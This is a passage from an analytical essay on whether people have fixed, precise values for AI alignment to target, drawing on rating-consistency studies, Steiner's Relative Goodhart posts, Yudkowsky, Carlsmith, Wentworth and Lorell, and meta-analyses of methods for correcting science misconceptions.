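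Ghafouri and colleagues measured how common inconsistency is in two sets of ratings on 100-point scales. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms, they scored how harmful requests were. A program picked out pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (19.9 per cent) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (35.7 per cent). In the most extreme case, someone gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to much the same request in different words.

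The headline percentages overstate the problem. In PRISM, the program matched pairs mainly by what the user had written, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs also had the same reply. The replies differed in the other 71, so the rater may have had good reason to score them differently. The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of requests, each rated by about a hundred people, and the researchers expected different scores for four of the pairs. In one of those four, one request asks how to win the trust of children under 12 and the other asks the same about teenagers. For the three pairs the researchers considered equivalent, a person's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71 per cent of the time and more than 30 points apart 17 per cent of the time.

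Ghafouri and colleagues sorted by hand the 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, reply and model were all identical. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement errors and 1 as a real but unsettled preference. They had selected all 44 because the scores differed, so these counts can't be used to estimate how often people give the same score again. The sorting also depended heavily on whether the researchers could imagine anyone having a preference about the item. They couldn't imagine one about greetings, so they classified all 18 greetings, thanks and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical scores.

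The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters scored requests about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of requests. They take this as evidence that inconsistency makes verdicts more permissive. Part of the effect may instead come from how consistency relates to strictness. Someone who scores nearly every request above 90 has little room to be inconsistent, so strict raters will tend to look reliable whether or not they have thought harder. Removing the inconsistent raters could then make a model stricter without making it reflect people's views more accurately. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing them would improve a trained model.

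### The same people three days later

A direct test is to show people the same pair of answers twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this with ten people, who judged pairs of chatbot answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Three days later they judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 per cent. Agreement was 74 per cent when they had first called one answer much better, and 59 per cent when they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, that gap could be due to chance. People could also answer "about the same", so in some of the 24 comparisons that changed, they may have dropped their preference rather than reversed it.

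This test avoids one weakness of the PRISM results, which is that a person may score everything 20 points higher on a good day and still rank the answers in the same order. In this study, people only had to say which answer they preferred.

The 68 per cent figure is harder to interpret, because two different accounts fit it. Setting aside the "about the same" answers, suppose people have a firm preference in 36 per cent of comparisons and choose at random in the rest. They would agree with themselves in the first 36 per cent and, by chance, in half of the remaining 64, which makes 68 per cent. Now suppose they have a weak preference in every comparison and pick the answer they favour 80 per cent of the time. They would agree with themselves in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 of cases, which is also 68 per cent. A third session wouldn't help, since under both accounts people would make the same choice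 all three times in 52 per cent of comparisons. The accounts differ only from the fourth session, when the figures are 44 and 41 per cent, so developers who collect one rating per item can't distinguish a weak preference from none.

### Inattention, noise and averages

The simplest objection is that people weren't paying attention. Inattention explains the greeting scores at least as well as a missing preference does, since a rater impatient to get on with the conversation could easily give 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks and vary with the type of content. The bets provide stronger evidence, because Lichtenstein and Slovic's fourteen students had careful instructions, real money at stake and reminders of their earlier answers.

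Noise probably explains some of the inconsistency, so a more sophisticated reply is that the field only needs a better model of noise, perhaps with a separate error rate for each rater or a term for the wording of each item. Collins and James (2015) attribute preference reversals to the way people are asked to respond combined with randomness in their choices. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that if someone picks A over B in 75 per cent of contexts, it can be reasonable to treat that as a weak preference for A. But a noise model has to assume a true value that the noise distorts. We could fit the students' answers by adding a term for pricing and another for choosing, and the model would still not determine whether the price or the choice shows what a bet is worth to them. That requires a normative assumption, of the sort Armstrong and Mindermann say we can't avoid.

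Others reply that errors average out over many raters, which is true when the errors are independent and as likely to go one way as the other. They weren't in Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, where the students priced the long shot higher in 88 per cent of cases but chose it in only 49 per cent. Asking many more students would make the answer to each question more exact but wouldn't resolve the conflict between the two answers.

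Wu tested how labelling errors affect a reward model by swapping the "better" and "worse" labels in a public set of chatbot comparisons. Swapping about 16 per cent of the labels at random halved the average gap between the scores of better and worse answers in a small model, and swapping about 33 per cent did so in a larger one. This suggests that averaging can cope with a fair amount of random error. But swapping the 30 per cent of pairs that were closest calls nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the 30 per cent that were clearest left it largely intact. This second test is harsher than real life, because Wu reversed every one of those close calls, whereas people with no view would get about half of them "wrong". Still, we would expect people's answers to be least stable on close calls.

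### Judgments that hold steady

Ghafouri and colleagues think many rating tasks are sound, particularly when one answer is clearly better than the other. They list signs of a genuine preference: it lasts over time, survives rewording, fits the person's related views and predicts what they do. The retest offers weak evidence that some preferences are genuine, since people agreed with themselves more often when their first preference was strong. Its researchers then tested their model only on the strong preferences.

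Repeating an answer isn't enough to show that someone has a settled preference. The student in Lichtenstein's interview chose the safe bet every time and priced the long shot higher every time, so retesting either question alone would have suggested that he had one. His answers conflict only when we compare his choices with his prices. Proposals to redesign how developers ask for ratings therefore often include varying the question as well as repeating it.

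Some preferences would surely pass every such test. People want to pay less for the same electricity and would rather win $16 than $4 at the same odds. A parent wants a sick child to recover before anyone asks. A defender of the fixed-target picture can add that most of these experiments used bets, mugs, faces and chatbot replies, and that deeper values may be firmer. The higher detection rates for moral questions give that view some support. But even a firm value may not decide a particular case. A rater who has always cared about honesty and kindness may never have compared them, and could weigh them differently from one day to the next when judging what a chatbot should say to a grieving widow. Developers probably need people's judgment most in cases like this, because a capable model can already tell a good answer from an obviously bad one.

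## Researchers who dropped the picture, and those who defend it

Some alignment researchers have written about how they came to doubt the fixed-target picture, and others about why they keep it. Like case reports in medicine, these accounts can reveal reasons for dropping or keeping the picture that nobody had considered, but they can't show how many researchers share those reasons.

Steiner gives the most detailed account in *Reducing Goodhart*, a sequence of five posts. He set out to write about AI designs that would escape Goodhart's law, but found that framing the problem this way led him to "talk complete nonsense". An AI that has learned a person's values is using a complicated proxy for their True Values, which he labels *V*. By the usual form of the law, the AI will fail unless its designers find *V* exactly, but Steiner decided that *V* does not exist.

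### From atoms to values

Steiner starts from the premise that people are physical systems with no utility function written in their brains. To say what a person values, an observer therefore has to choose a model of that person. The observer must decide which atoms belong to the person, what to do when the person says different things at different times, and how to extend the person's wants to situations they have never faced. Several models can fit the same facts, as they do for the reluctant heroin addict. Steiner concludes that we can compare inferred values only with other inferred values, never with the True Values.

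The blogger nostalgebraist similarly argues that explaining why a proxy gave bad results requires a standard for judging them, and that on close inspection this standard "has Goodhart problems of its own".

Steiner still thinks it makes sense to talk about what people want. He compares a preference to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature without describing its molecules, but works only under certain conditions. "She prefers two bananas to one" is useful in the same way if it predicts what she does at breakfast, at work and after reading a leaflet against bananas. He calls such a preference competent. If her answer depends on which of two arguments she read first, the preference is not competent, even if she states it sincerely.

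The weakest step is the claim that several models fit. Armstrong and Mindermann proved this for behaviour, but their theorem leaves out how the brain produces the behaviour. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner extends the claim to someone who knows the exact state of his brain, but only conditionally. If that knowledge still leaves room for different conclusions about what he wants, Steiner argues, then the intuition that he has one set of True Values is no foundation for an AI. Nobody has shown that the knowledge would leave such room in most of the cases that matter.

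### Absolute and Relative Goodhart

Steiner calls the usual version of Goodhart's law Absolute Goodhart, because it measures an AI against fixed human values. He replaces it with Relative Goodhart, the claim that making the world extremely good by one interpretation of human values tends to make it bad by others.

He gives the example of an AI that builds ten models of your taste in food. Nine of them rate a strange dish at 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it at 1,000. Suppose that all ten rate your usual curry at 8. If exactly one model is true and the AI can't tell which, it might take the average:

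(9 × 2 + 1,000) ÷ 10 = 101.8

The strange dish easily beats the curry. On the absolute view, serving it is a gamble on which model is right, and if you hate the dish, the AI guessed wrong. On the relative view, there is no right model, and the models' wild disagreement is a sign that the AI has gone beyond the range where "what you like" has a clear meaning, so it should give more weight to the pessimistic models and serve the curry.

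Steiner says this caution wouldn't make sense if one of the models were the true one. That seems too strong, because someone who believes in True Values can also be cautious, suspecting that a score of 1,000 out of 10 is an error and marking it down. In a reply to a reader, Steiner accepts that a standard correction for over-optimistic estimates would keep an AI close to its data.

The two versions differ more on questions such as whether it is good for someone to be copied into a computer by a process that destroys their brain. Steiner expects similar people to disagree about this, and one person's answer to depend on the order in which they read certain books. If True Values exist, the AI's decision is right or wrong, and more research might show which. Otherwise, people can still ask whether they accept how the AI reached its decision.

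In simpler cases, both versions lead to the same conclusion. Trainers once gave dolphins fish for each piece of litter they brought out of the pool, and the dolphins learned to hoard litter and tear it into smaller pieces. In any sensible model of the trainers, they want a clean pool, so calling that their True Value does no harm. Steiner noticed that most standard examples of Goodhart's law are like this one.

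That observation seems to be a large part of why he changed his mind. He reports no experiment and no new data. His principle ruled out every design he applied it to, so he asked why he trusted it. He found that he had learned it from examples where nobody disputes what people wanted. He also had an alternative, and he credits the main ideas to Stuart Armstrong. This fits the 1982 account of conceptual change by Posner and colleagues, in which people must be dissatisfied with an old idea before they replace it.

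Absolute Goodhart is discouraging, but it may still be true, and value learning may be hopeless. Steiner's dissatisfaction explains why he looked for another view, but the case for that view has to rest on his argument about models. His posts also don't establish that he ever believed, on reflection, that people have a *V*. He may have doubted it for years and then noticed he was using a tool that depended on it.

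The researcher Buck Shlegeris had similar doubts, and called modelling humans with utility functions "just a really sad state to be in". Shah broadly agreed, but thought there was around a 10 per cent chance that treating people as utility maximisers would turn out all right as an approximation.

### Objections from his readers

One reader objected that Steiner had shown only that True Values are hard to find. The reader argued that whoever infers the values has to choose a model and resolve inconsistencies, but good values could still exist to be inferred. Steiner replied that he was mainly criticizing the habit of judging an AI against a person's actual utility, and that he wanted a way to discuss misalignment without that standard. The reader answered that Steiner seemed to be calling the standard wrong while arguing only that it was too difficult to use. Steiner agreed that he needed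 to be clearer, and later rewrote the sequence. The objection still has some force against the rewritten version, because Steiner still assumes that if several models fit what we know, several would also fit everything there is to know.

Another reader saw no problem with preferences that vary with circumstances. He prefers apples in the ancestral environment and Doritos in the modern one, and in some future one he might prefer simulated wafers that trigger bliss. He argued that an AI need only check which environment he is in before feeding him, and that if it can also choose the environment, it can put him in the one he likes best. He admitted that his modern self might want to move to the future while his ancestral self was terrified by the idea, but he thought this no worse than preferring oranges when holding an apple and apples when holding an orange.

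Steiner denied that people have coherent preferences even within one environment. The proposal builds a large utility function out of small local ones, which someone has to infer from a person who is sometimes irrational. Lichtenstein and Slovic's preference reversals support him, since they occurred within a single experiment.

A subtler objection is that Goodhart's law was never meant to describe people, only to show that optimising a proxy is dangerous even in the best case, where good values exist and the proxy is close to them. A proof that a task is impossible can assume any advantage, and the task should only get harder if people have no True Values. Neth uses the law in roughly this way in *Against Proxy Optimization*, assuming that we care about health and measure step counts, then asking when maximising step counts does harm.

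But removing the target may not make the task harder. Guessing one particular number between 1 and 1,000 is much harder than guessing any of 300 acceptable ones. Steiner hopes alignment is similar, and describes the goal as landing somewhere in a "fuzzy blob" of values that one could reasonably attribute to us. If he is right, the case with True Values isn't the best case, and the impossibility result doesn't extend to the case without them. The result is still a good warning to anyone who plans to find one exact function and maximise it.

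In a later discussion, someone argued that if there is no fact about what a person wants overall, there is also no fact about whether an AI is aligned with that person, and so no alignment problem. Relative Goodhart offers a partial answer, which is that an AI can clearly fail even without a single definition of success. An AI that fills the pool with shredded litter has failed under any reasonable interpretation of what its trainers wanted, and the same is true of an AI that kills its user and what the user wanted.

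### Yudkowsky on the fragility of value

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the best-known argument that an AI's values must be almost exactly right. He holds that a future that doesn't inherit human morals in detail "will contain almost nothing of worth". He thinks value is fragile because losing one component can ruin everything. An AI that understood happiness but not boredom might find the single best experience and replay it forever. One that left out consciousness might fill the galaxy with flourishing machines that feel nothing. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out and tests this argument in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*.

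Carlsmith reconstructs the reasoning behind this as a form of Goodhart's law. Among ordinary plans, a slightly wrong utility function mostly agrees with the right one, since both rank feeding the hungry above burning down hospitals. But a powerful optimiser searches far beyond ordinary plans, to every possible arrangement of matter. If the two functions are uncorrelated across those arrangements, the one that scores highest on the wrong function will probably score about as well on the right function as a random arrangement, which would contain no people or music.

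He doesn't think the argument is airtight, because it needs an explanation of when and why the two functions diverge. He also cites Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples are fairly particular kinds of "slightly wrong", such as deleting boredom altogether instead of overrating it by 2 per cent.

Carlsmith's main worry is that the argument also applies to people. Some of his friends would welcome endless repeated bliss, or life in a machine that simulates good experiences. If small differences in values are fatal under extreme optimisation, then a world run by those friends would be worthless to Yudkowsky, and his would presumably be poor for them. The reasoning even applies within one life, because reading a book or falling in love slightly changes a person's values. If taken to its conclusion, it implies that each of us should trust only our present self with the future. Carlsmith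 stresses that Yudkowsky doesn't hold this view, and Carlsmith himself expects that many people would do far better with such power than a misaligned AI would.

Fragility supports the fixed-target picture less than it first appears to. It implies that a good description of human values must be long and detailed, but not that only one description is correct. Steiner agrees that values are complex and fragile in this sense, and worries about the same empty futures, because they would be bad under every reasonable model of human values.

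### Where reflection would lead

In 2004, Yudkowsky first described coherent extrapolated volition, the idea that an AI should aim at what we would want if we knew more and had reflected further, rather than at what we want today. The AI should act where those extrapolated wishes agree. Aiming at the reluctant addict's extrapolated wishes means asking what he would want if he understood exactly what heroin was doing to him and had spent years thinking it over with a clear head.

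This proposal keeps a fixed target but moves it to the end of a long process of reflection. People's present wants can be vague, unstable and contradictory without harming the proposal. An addict, for example, need not have an opinion today about a treatment nobody has mentioned to him. But the reflection has to reach a definite conclusion, and for the proposal to serve everyone, different people have to reach similar conclusions.

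Carlsmith points out that Yudkowsky's explanation of why AI systems will end up with alien goals also raises doubts about whether human values converge on reflection. Yudkowsky says that false beliefs get corrected because they lead to failed predictions, but nothing similar corrects a utility function. An agent tidying up its values could therefore settle at any of many stopping points, all consistent and each satisfactory to the agent that reaches it. People also start with a tangle of half-consistent motives and tidy them up in ways that depend on accidents. Carlsmith calls it a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis" that human reflection nevertheless converges. To illustrate how it might not, he quotes Scott Alexander's remark that moral systems agree about theft and charity because people built them from the same everyday cases. Pushed to extremes, one system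 implies that we should cover the universe with rats on heroin, and another that we should sing hymns for ever inside giant jewelled cubes.

A defender can reply that people start out far closer to one another than to an AI, since they have similar bodies, genes and upbringings. That makes convergence more likely, but nobody knows how close people must start out in order to converge.

One of Steiner's readers suggested defining *V* as our coherent extrapolated volition. Someone replied that the idea isn't a utility function and "is mostly poetry". An engineer certainly couldn't compute it, but a loose description can still refer to something definite, as "whoever wins the next election" does.

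A more modest version appeared in a November 2025 discussion. The writer expected to work out "My Real Values" only after learning much more philosophy, and until then aimed to keep options open and avoid anything that might turn out to be terrible. This policy works reasonably well even if there is no final answer, because avoiding irreversible mistakes also makes sense for someone whose values are still forming.

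### Wentworth and Lorell on Harry Potter

John Wentworth and David Lorell, who argued that agents often have reason to fill in their missing preferences, defend the reality of values in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*. They begin with how people talk. Someone who says "I thought I wanted to be a lawyer, but I hated it" is reporting a mistaken belief about their own values, so the belief ought to be about something.

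On their account, the brain treats its reward signals as evidence of what it values. Suppose a woman tries escamoles for the first time, enjoys them, and concludes that they are good. Then she learns that they are ant larvae, and disgust lowers her opinion of them. Later she realizes that she would feel disgust at eating any insect, whatever her values were, so the disgust is weak evidence about her values. She raises her opinion of escamoles again, much as a scientist would discount a reading from a faulty thermometer.

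On this view, values are like Harry Potter, who doesn't exist as an object in the world. Readers can still be wrong about him and learn more about him, and anyone trying to predict the text of the books would do badly without the idea of one particular boy. Similarly, a person's values are real to the extent that a consistent set of values makes the brain's reward signals shorter to describe. Wentworth and Lorell accept that this is an empirical claim and, unlike most other defenders, name a result that would prove them wrong. If reward signals turn out not to compress in this way, they say, the sceptic would be "entirely correct".

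Their criterion also helps with a problem in Becker and Murphy's model, where any apparent change in values could count as a new input to the same function. A reader raised the case of rats that find salt unpleasant until they are deprived of it, and then find it rewarding. The reader thought it more illuminating to say that the rats had valued a healthy internal balance all along. The reply was that the rats' values changed only if two sets of values, one for each period, give a shorter description of the reward signals than a single set does. Wentworth and Lorell think that ageing and pregnancy sometimes really change people's values.

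The reluctant addict is a harder case for them. They compare a drug rush to a television whose screen suddenly turns half blue. A viewer would conclude that the television had broken, and a sensible person will conclude that the drug is interfering with the reward signal. But one reader pointed out that some users say they love the drug and others say it has hijacked them, and argued that these users differ mainly in whether they like the idea of themselves taking it. Wentworth later told another reader that heroin already lets people overwrite their values. That is consistent with the television comparison if a single rush is misleading evidence and years of use change the values themselves. But during those years the addict would go from being misled about his values to having new ones, and the shortest description of his rewards might not place that change at any exact point.

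Wentworth and Lorell start from signals inside the brain rather than from behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result about simplicity doesn't refute them. But they would still have to show that one account of a person's rewards is clearly shorter than its rivals. Another reader noted that learning *about* something implies getting closer to a fact, and doubted that people's desires converge on anything as they learn. Wentworth and Lorell allow that some of a person's beliefs about their values may refer to something real and others may not.

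If anything, Wentworth has become more cautious. In *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, published in November 2025, he writes that we don't know what human values are "or even whether they're A Thing at all". He suggests looking for them in whatever feels "yummy" when we imagine it, and distinguishes them from goodness, which he thinks we mostly absorb from parents, teachers and books. A reader objected that taking groceries to a sick friend felt annoying, not yummy, though they firmly valued helping sick friends. If that counts as a value, looking for what feels yummy would miss some values.

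### Moral realists

Moral realists believe that some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone wants. A reader asked Wentworth about a sadist who enjoys torturing animals. Wentworth answered that in a world where nearly all humans enjoyed it, those humans should, according to their own values, torture lots of animals. A realist would say they were all making a moral mistake.

Moral realism, which is sometimes taken to support the fixed-target picture, places the target in moral facts rather than in people's values. If cruelty is wrong regardless of what people want, there may be a single correct answer for an AI to find, even if people's own values are vague, changeable and partly invented on the spot. An AI that found that answer would be aligned with morality, but possibly not with its user. Realism could help coherent extrapolated volition more directly, because moral facts would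 give different people a reason to reach the same conclusions when they reflect.

A short forum post, *Contra hard moral anti-realism*, stays closer to human wants. It responds to the claim that "you can't find 'values' in reality" by pointing out that each of us knows directly whether we like a sensation, and can assume that other people's likes are similar. The writer presents these points as intuitions, not a full argument, but they make it hard to deny that some wants exist before anyone asks about them, such as the wish to take your hand off a hot stove. They don't establish exactly how bad a burnt hand is compared with a broken promise, and two people who find burns equally painful can still disagree about what is worth enduring one for.

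Here is how these positions treat the four claims.

| Position | Existence | Precision | Stability | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steiner | Only as part of a model of the person | No | No | No |
| Separate preferences for each environment | Yes | Yes, within an environment | Only while the environment stays the same | Yes |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | After reflection, and not necessarily before | After reflection | For the end point, not for present wants | Only if reflection converges |
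| Wentworth and Lorell | Yes, as far as values compress rewards | Assumed in their model of decisions | No | For each person, if one account is clearly shortest |
| Moral realism | Of moral facts; open for personal values | Open | Usually, for moral facts | For moral facts; open for personal values |

No position in the table keeps all four claims about the wants a person has today. The reader who used the apples and Doritos example comes closest, but gives up the claim that wants are stable across environments. The strongest defenders have mostly moved the target from today's wants to either what a person would want at the end of reflection or a pattern in the brain's rewards.

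### Minds that changed in opposite directions

Wentworth changed his mind in the opposite direction. As an undergraduate in systems biology, he was sure that living things were inherently messy, and he argued to his adviser that this made some of their research goals unrealistic. He later decided that he had been completely wrong, and that biology looks messy mainly to people who haven't yet found the right concepts. He expects the same to be true of human values. In a debate with Steiner, he argued that the economic value of nails seems complicated, yet a competitive market with reputations for good workmanship reliably produces useful ones. Steiner answered that a nail factory's revenue tracks the quality of its nails only in conditions close to today's, and would stop doing so if the factory owner became too clever or the economy too irrational.

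Steiner and Wentworth each describe an experience that reversed an earlier intuition, and they now have opposite expectations. Steiner was trying to design something that needed a *V*, and Wentworth was studying cells that turned out to have more order than he had expected. Neither story is much evidence about human values, but together they suggest that working closely on a hard problem can change an assumption, and that the direction of the change depends on the problem.

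Their readers' comments show little sign that others have changed their minds. One reader who called Steiner's sequence excellent had already reached about the same conclusion independently. The reader with the apples and Doritos said he would keep his opinion until he saw a specific technical problem that seemed threatening. Another had believed for years that values are descriptions we invent afterwards to explain our behaviour. This reader agreed with the main claim of the Harry Potter post, but was told that the post claims nothing of the kind, and had apparently fitted a new argument into an old belief, as physics students often do.

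These stories also come from people who chose to tell them on forums where readers reward a surprising change of mind. A researcher who asks what *V* is, decides that it is a harmless simplification and goes back to work has no change of mind to post about. Nobody recorded what Steiner's readers believed before they read him, or what similar researchers who never read him came to believe.

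## Controlled trials of methods for changing misconceptions

We can't tell from the stories of Steiner and his readers whether his argument would change the minds of people who encountered it in a course. Education researchers study such questions with controlled trials, in which they test a group of students, teach some with a new method and the rest another way, and then test everyone again. Most of these trials concern science, where the teacher knows the right answer.

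### Four methods

Suppose a single loop of wire runs from a battery through two identical bulbs and back. Many students expect the first bulb to be brighter, because they think it uses up some of the current before the rest reaches the second. In fact, the same current flows through both bulbs, so they are equally bright.

One way to tackle this idea is a refutation text, in which the writer states the mistaken idea, says outright that it is wrong, and gives the correct one, often with an explanation (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024, *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions*). An ordinary textbook passage usually contains only the last part.

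Schroeder and Kucera (2022), in *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning*, use a theory of memory to explain why refutation texts might work. According to this theory, people never erase an old idea. Reading about it brings it back to mind, and the correct idea follows immediately, so the reader has both in mind and can notice that they conflict. The correct idea is then more likely to come to mind first next time. Danielson and colleagues mention a rival explanation. Refutation texts tend to be more coherent and to explain causes better than ordinary texts, and these qualities may be what helps, rather than the refutation itself.

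In cognitive conflict, the teacher asks students to predict which bulb will be brighter and then switches on the circuit. A wrong prediction is meant to make them dissatisfied with their old idea, which is the first condition for conceptual change in the 1982 account by Posner and colleagues. This doesn't always work, because a student can decide instead that the bulbs weren't identical.

A bridging analogy starts from a case that students already get right and moves in small steps to one they get wrong. Many students don't believe that a table pushes up on a book lying on it, but they accept that a spring pushes back against a hand. So the teacher replaces the hand with a book, then the spring with a thin plank that sags under the book, and finally the plank with a table, which sags too little to see. This method builds on students' intuitions, as Smith and colleagues recommend.

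The psychologist Michelene Chi developed the theory behind the fourth method, ontological category shift. On her account, students who think a bulb uses up current have put current in the wrong basic category. They treat it as a substance, like water in a hose, so they expect it to behave like one in every new problem. Her theory implies that correcting one mistake at a time won't help much, so the teacher should first introduce the category that current belongs to.

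### Pooled results

A meta-analysis combines the results of many trials. The ones here measure effects with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' average scores in standard deviations, adjusted slightly for small samples. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points. *Effectiveness of Conceptual Change Strategies in Science Education* (Paçacı, 2022) pooled 218 studies of the last three methods, with 18,051 students. Schroeder and Kucera pooled 44 comparisons, involving 3,869 people, of refutation texts with other teaching, usually another text.

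| Method | Studies or comparisons | Average effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive conflict | 150 | 1.10 | 0.99 to 1.21 |
| Bridging analogies | 30 | 1.06 | 0.84 to 1.28 |
| Ontological category shift | 9 | 0.88 | 0.50 to 1.26 |
| All of Paçacı's studies | 218 | 1.10 | 1.01 to 1.19 |
| Refutation text | 44 | 0.41 | 0.30 to 0.51 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 1.10 means the average student taught by the new method would score higher than about 86 per cent of the comparison group. For an effect of 0.41, the figure is about 66 per cent.

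The measured effect of refutation texts was less than half that of the other methods, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the comparison groups were so different. Paçacı's studies compared the new methods with traditional teaching. A class that learns through cognitive conflict may also get more experiments, more discussion and a more enthusiastic teacher, any of which could raise its scores. Schroeder and Kucera accepted a trial only if the comparison group received the same general information, so their 0.41 comes closer to measuring what the refutation adds to a decent explanation. A refutation text is also a much smaller change than a redesigned set of lessons.

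Experimenters often write their own tests, which can widen the gap further. Someone who designs a week of lessons about whether bulbs use up current will probably test exactly that. If the traditional class spent the week calculating voltages, part of the difference in scores just reflects what each class covered.

Small samples and publication bias can inflate the results too. With 20 students in each group, a difference has to reach about 0.64 standard deviations to be statistically significant, while with 200 in each group, 0.2 is enough. If researchers mostly publish significant results, the published small trials will tend to overestimate the effect. In Paçacı's cognitive-conflict studies, larger samples tended to produce smaller effects. One correction for this lowered the average effect from 1.10 to 0.94, and a stricter one, which Paçacı considers over-conservative, lowered it to 0.69.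 For bridging analogies, the corrected average was 0.87, with an interval that extended down to zero.

But simple publication bias doesn't fit all of the evidence. Doctoral students usually have to write up whatever they find, so publication bias should make the effects in journal articles larger than those in dissertations. In the cognitive-conflict studies, however, the average effect was 1.39 in dissertations and 1.03 in articles. Schroeder and Kucera did find the expected pattern, with average effects of 0.11 in six theses and 0.45 in 36 journal articles. Their overall average effect fell to 0.28 when they adjusted for possibly missing studies, although their other checks showed little sign of bias.

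Differences in the comparison groups, the tests and the amount of teaching are more likely than sample size or bias to explain the gap between the two headline figures, but the averages can't show how much each contributed. Sample sizes were similar, averaging about 83 students in Paçacı's studies and about 88 in Schroeder and Kucera's comparisons. The figures also remain far apart after correcting for bias, at 0.93 for Paçacı and 0.28 for Schroeder and Kucera.

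Effects also varied widely between studies. The journal version of Paçacı's thesis, *Effectiveness of conceptual change strategies in science education* (2024), estimates that a new trial of the same general kind could find an effect anywhere between 0.19 and 2.38. The lower end may be too high, because the thesis puts the standard deviation of the true effects at 0.59, which by the usual formula would extend the range down to about zero. A teacher who adopts one of these methods may therefore get a result far from the average.

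### How well refutation texts hold up

The effect for refutation texts is smaller but easier to trust. In 39 of Schroeder and Kucera's 44 comparisons, researchers assigned people to groups at random, and only five comparisons favoured the other group. Schroeder and Kucera used the latest test available in each trial, and the benefit was about as large after a week or a month as on the same day. Only two comparisons included a test more than a month later. Refutation texts also did well when they were less than 10 per cent longer than the comparison text, so the extra words alone don't explain the benefit.

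Methods for changing misconceptions may work less well on alignment researchers than on children. The average effect was 0.71 for pupils aged roughly 11 to 14 and 0.33 for university students, although the variation between age groups could be due to chance.

Danielson and colleagues later gathered a larger collection of 71 articles, 18 of them unpublished, with 111 samples of readers. They found a consistent advantage for refutation texts. They also examined 26 features of the texts, readers and trials, including whether the topic was controversial, and found that none changed how effective the texts were.

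That result may not carry over to a disputed subject like human values. The controversial topics in such trials include vaccines, evolution and climate change, on which the public is divided but scientists mostly agree, whereas alignment researchers disagree among themselves about whether people have fixed values. Schroeder and Kucera also counted only factual learning, leaving out tests of beliefs and opinions. They say it is still unclear how much a reader's existing ideas affect the benefit, and expect this to matter more as researchers take up subjects with no clear scientific answer.

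Danielson and colleagues point out that a single text can change someone's mind about one claim, such as whether a vaccine causes infertility, without changing how they understand viruses or fertility. Most researchers in the field think that deeper-rooted ideas need longer, more interactive teaching. Similarly, someone could accept that people answer questions about bets inconsistently and still believe that a true utility function lies behind their answers.

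Danielson and colleagues report that backfire effects from refutations now seem rare and small. Some psychologists used to worry that refutations would backfire, either by making a false idea more familiar or by provoking people whose identity depends on it.

### Teaching the category first

In *Commonsense Conceptions of Emergent Processes*, Chi (2005) tries to explain why some misconceptions survive years of teaching while others disappear quickly. She distinguishes direct processes from emergent ones. In *Learning about Emergence and Heat Transfer*, Chi illustrates the difference with two V-shaped formations. Aeroplanes flying in a V are an example of a direct process, because the lead pilot tells the others where to go. Geese flying in a V are an example of an emergent process, because no goose arranges the pattern. Each bird flies slightly behind another, where the air resists it least,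 and the V arises from all of them doing this at once.

Dye spreading through water is emergent too. Suppose there are 1,000 dye molecules in the left half of a tank and 100 in the right half, and that one in ten crosses the middle each second. In the first second, 100 molecules cross to the right and 10 to the left. The dye appears to flow to the right, although each molecule moves at random. Once there are 550 on each side, 55 cross each way every second, so the colour stops changing while the molecules keep moving. Students tend to think that the molecules are trying to spread out, and that they stop moving when the colour is even.

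Students also make mistakes about direct processes, such as the flow of blood. They might think, for example, that blood travels from the heart to the body and back in a single loop, without a separate trip to the lungs. Chi expects this mistake to be easier to correct because the student already has the right kind of process in mind. Learning that a whale is a mammal is easy for a different reason, which is that the student already knows the category "mammal". Most students have never encountered the category of emergent processes, so they can't move diffusion or electric current into it.

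Chi thinks precise definitions of the two kinds are probably impossible, and she has renamed the second kind several times. This makes the theory harder to test, because researchers may be tempted to classify a concept as emergent after seeing students struggle with it.

James Slotta tested the theory with Chi for his doctorate. Slotta (2010) recalls that they did the work between 1993 and 1995 and published it as a conference paper in 1996, but not as a journal article until 2006. The conference paper, *Understanding Constraint-Based Processes* (Slotta and Chi, 1996), describes an experiment with 22 students at the University of Pittsburgh who had no university-level science and no formal training in electricity. They attended two sessions of about two hours each.

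In the first session, everyone answered eight questions about simple circuits and explained their answers. The students in one group then worked through a computer lesson of about 25 pages on what Slotta and Chi at that time called equilibration processes. It didn't mention electricity. The lesson used two examples, air expanding in a cylinder and one liquid spreading through another, to teach four features:

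- The process has no simple chain of cause and effect.
- Its parts interact and move towards a balance.
- The overall pattern is the combined result of many small events that happen independently and at the same time.
- The process has no real beginning or end, and carries on even after it reaches a balance.

The lesson taught the first feature by contrasting two cylinders, each with a piston on top. One was packed with marbles, so each new marble pushed its neighbours, which pushed the piston up. The other contained air. Pumping in more molecules also raised the piston, but only because more of them were hitting it, and nobody could trace the rise to a particular push. The control group read a textbook passage on gases and fluids that was about as difficult as the lesson.

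In the second session, both groups read the same thirty or so paragraphs about electricity from a standard textbook, with the usual comparison to flowing water removed. They then answered the circuit questions again. Scores rose by 29 per cent in the trained group and 8 per cent in the control group. If the training had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise less than 2 per cent of the time (*p* = 0.017).

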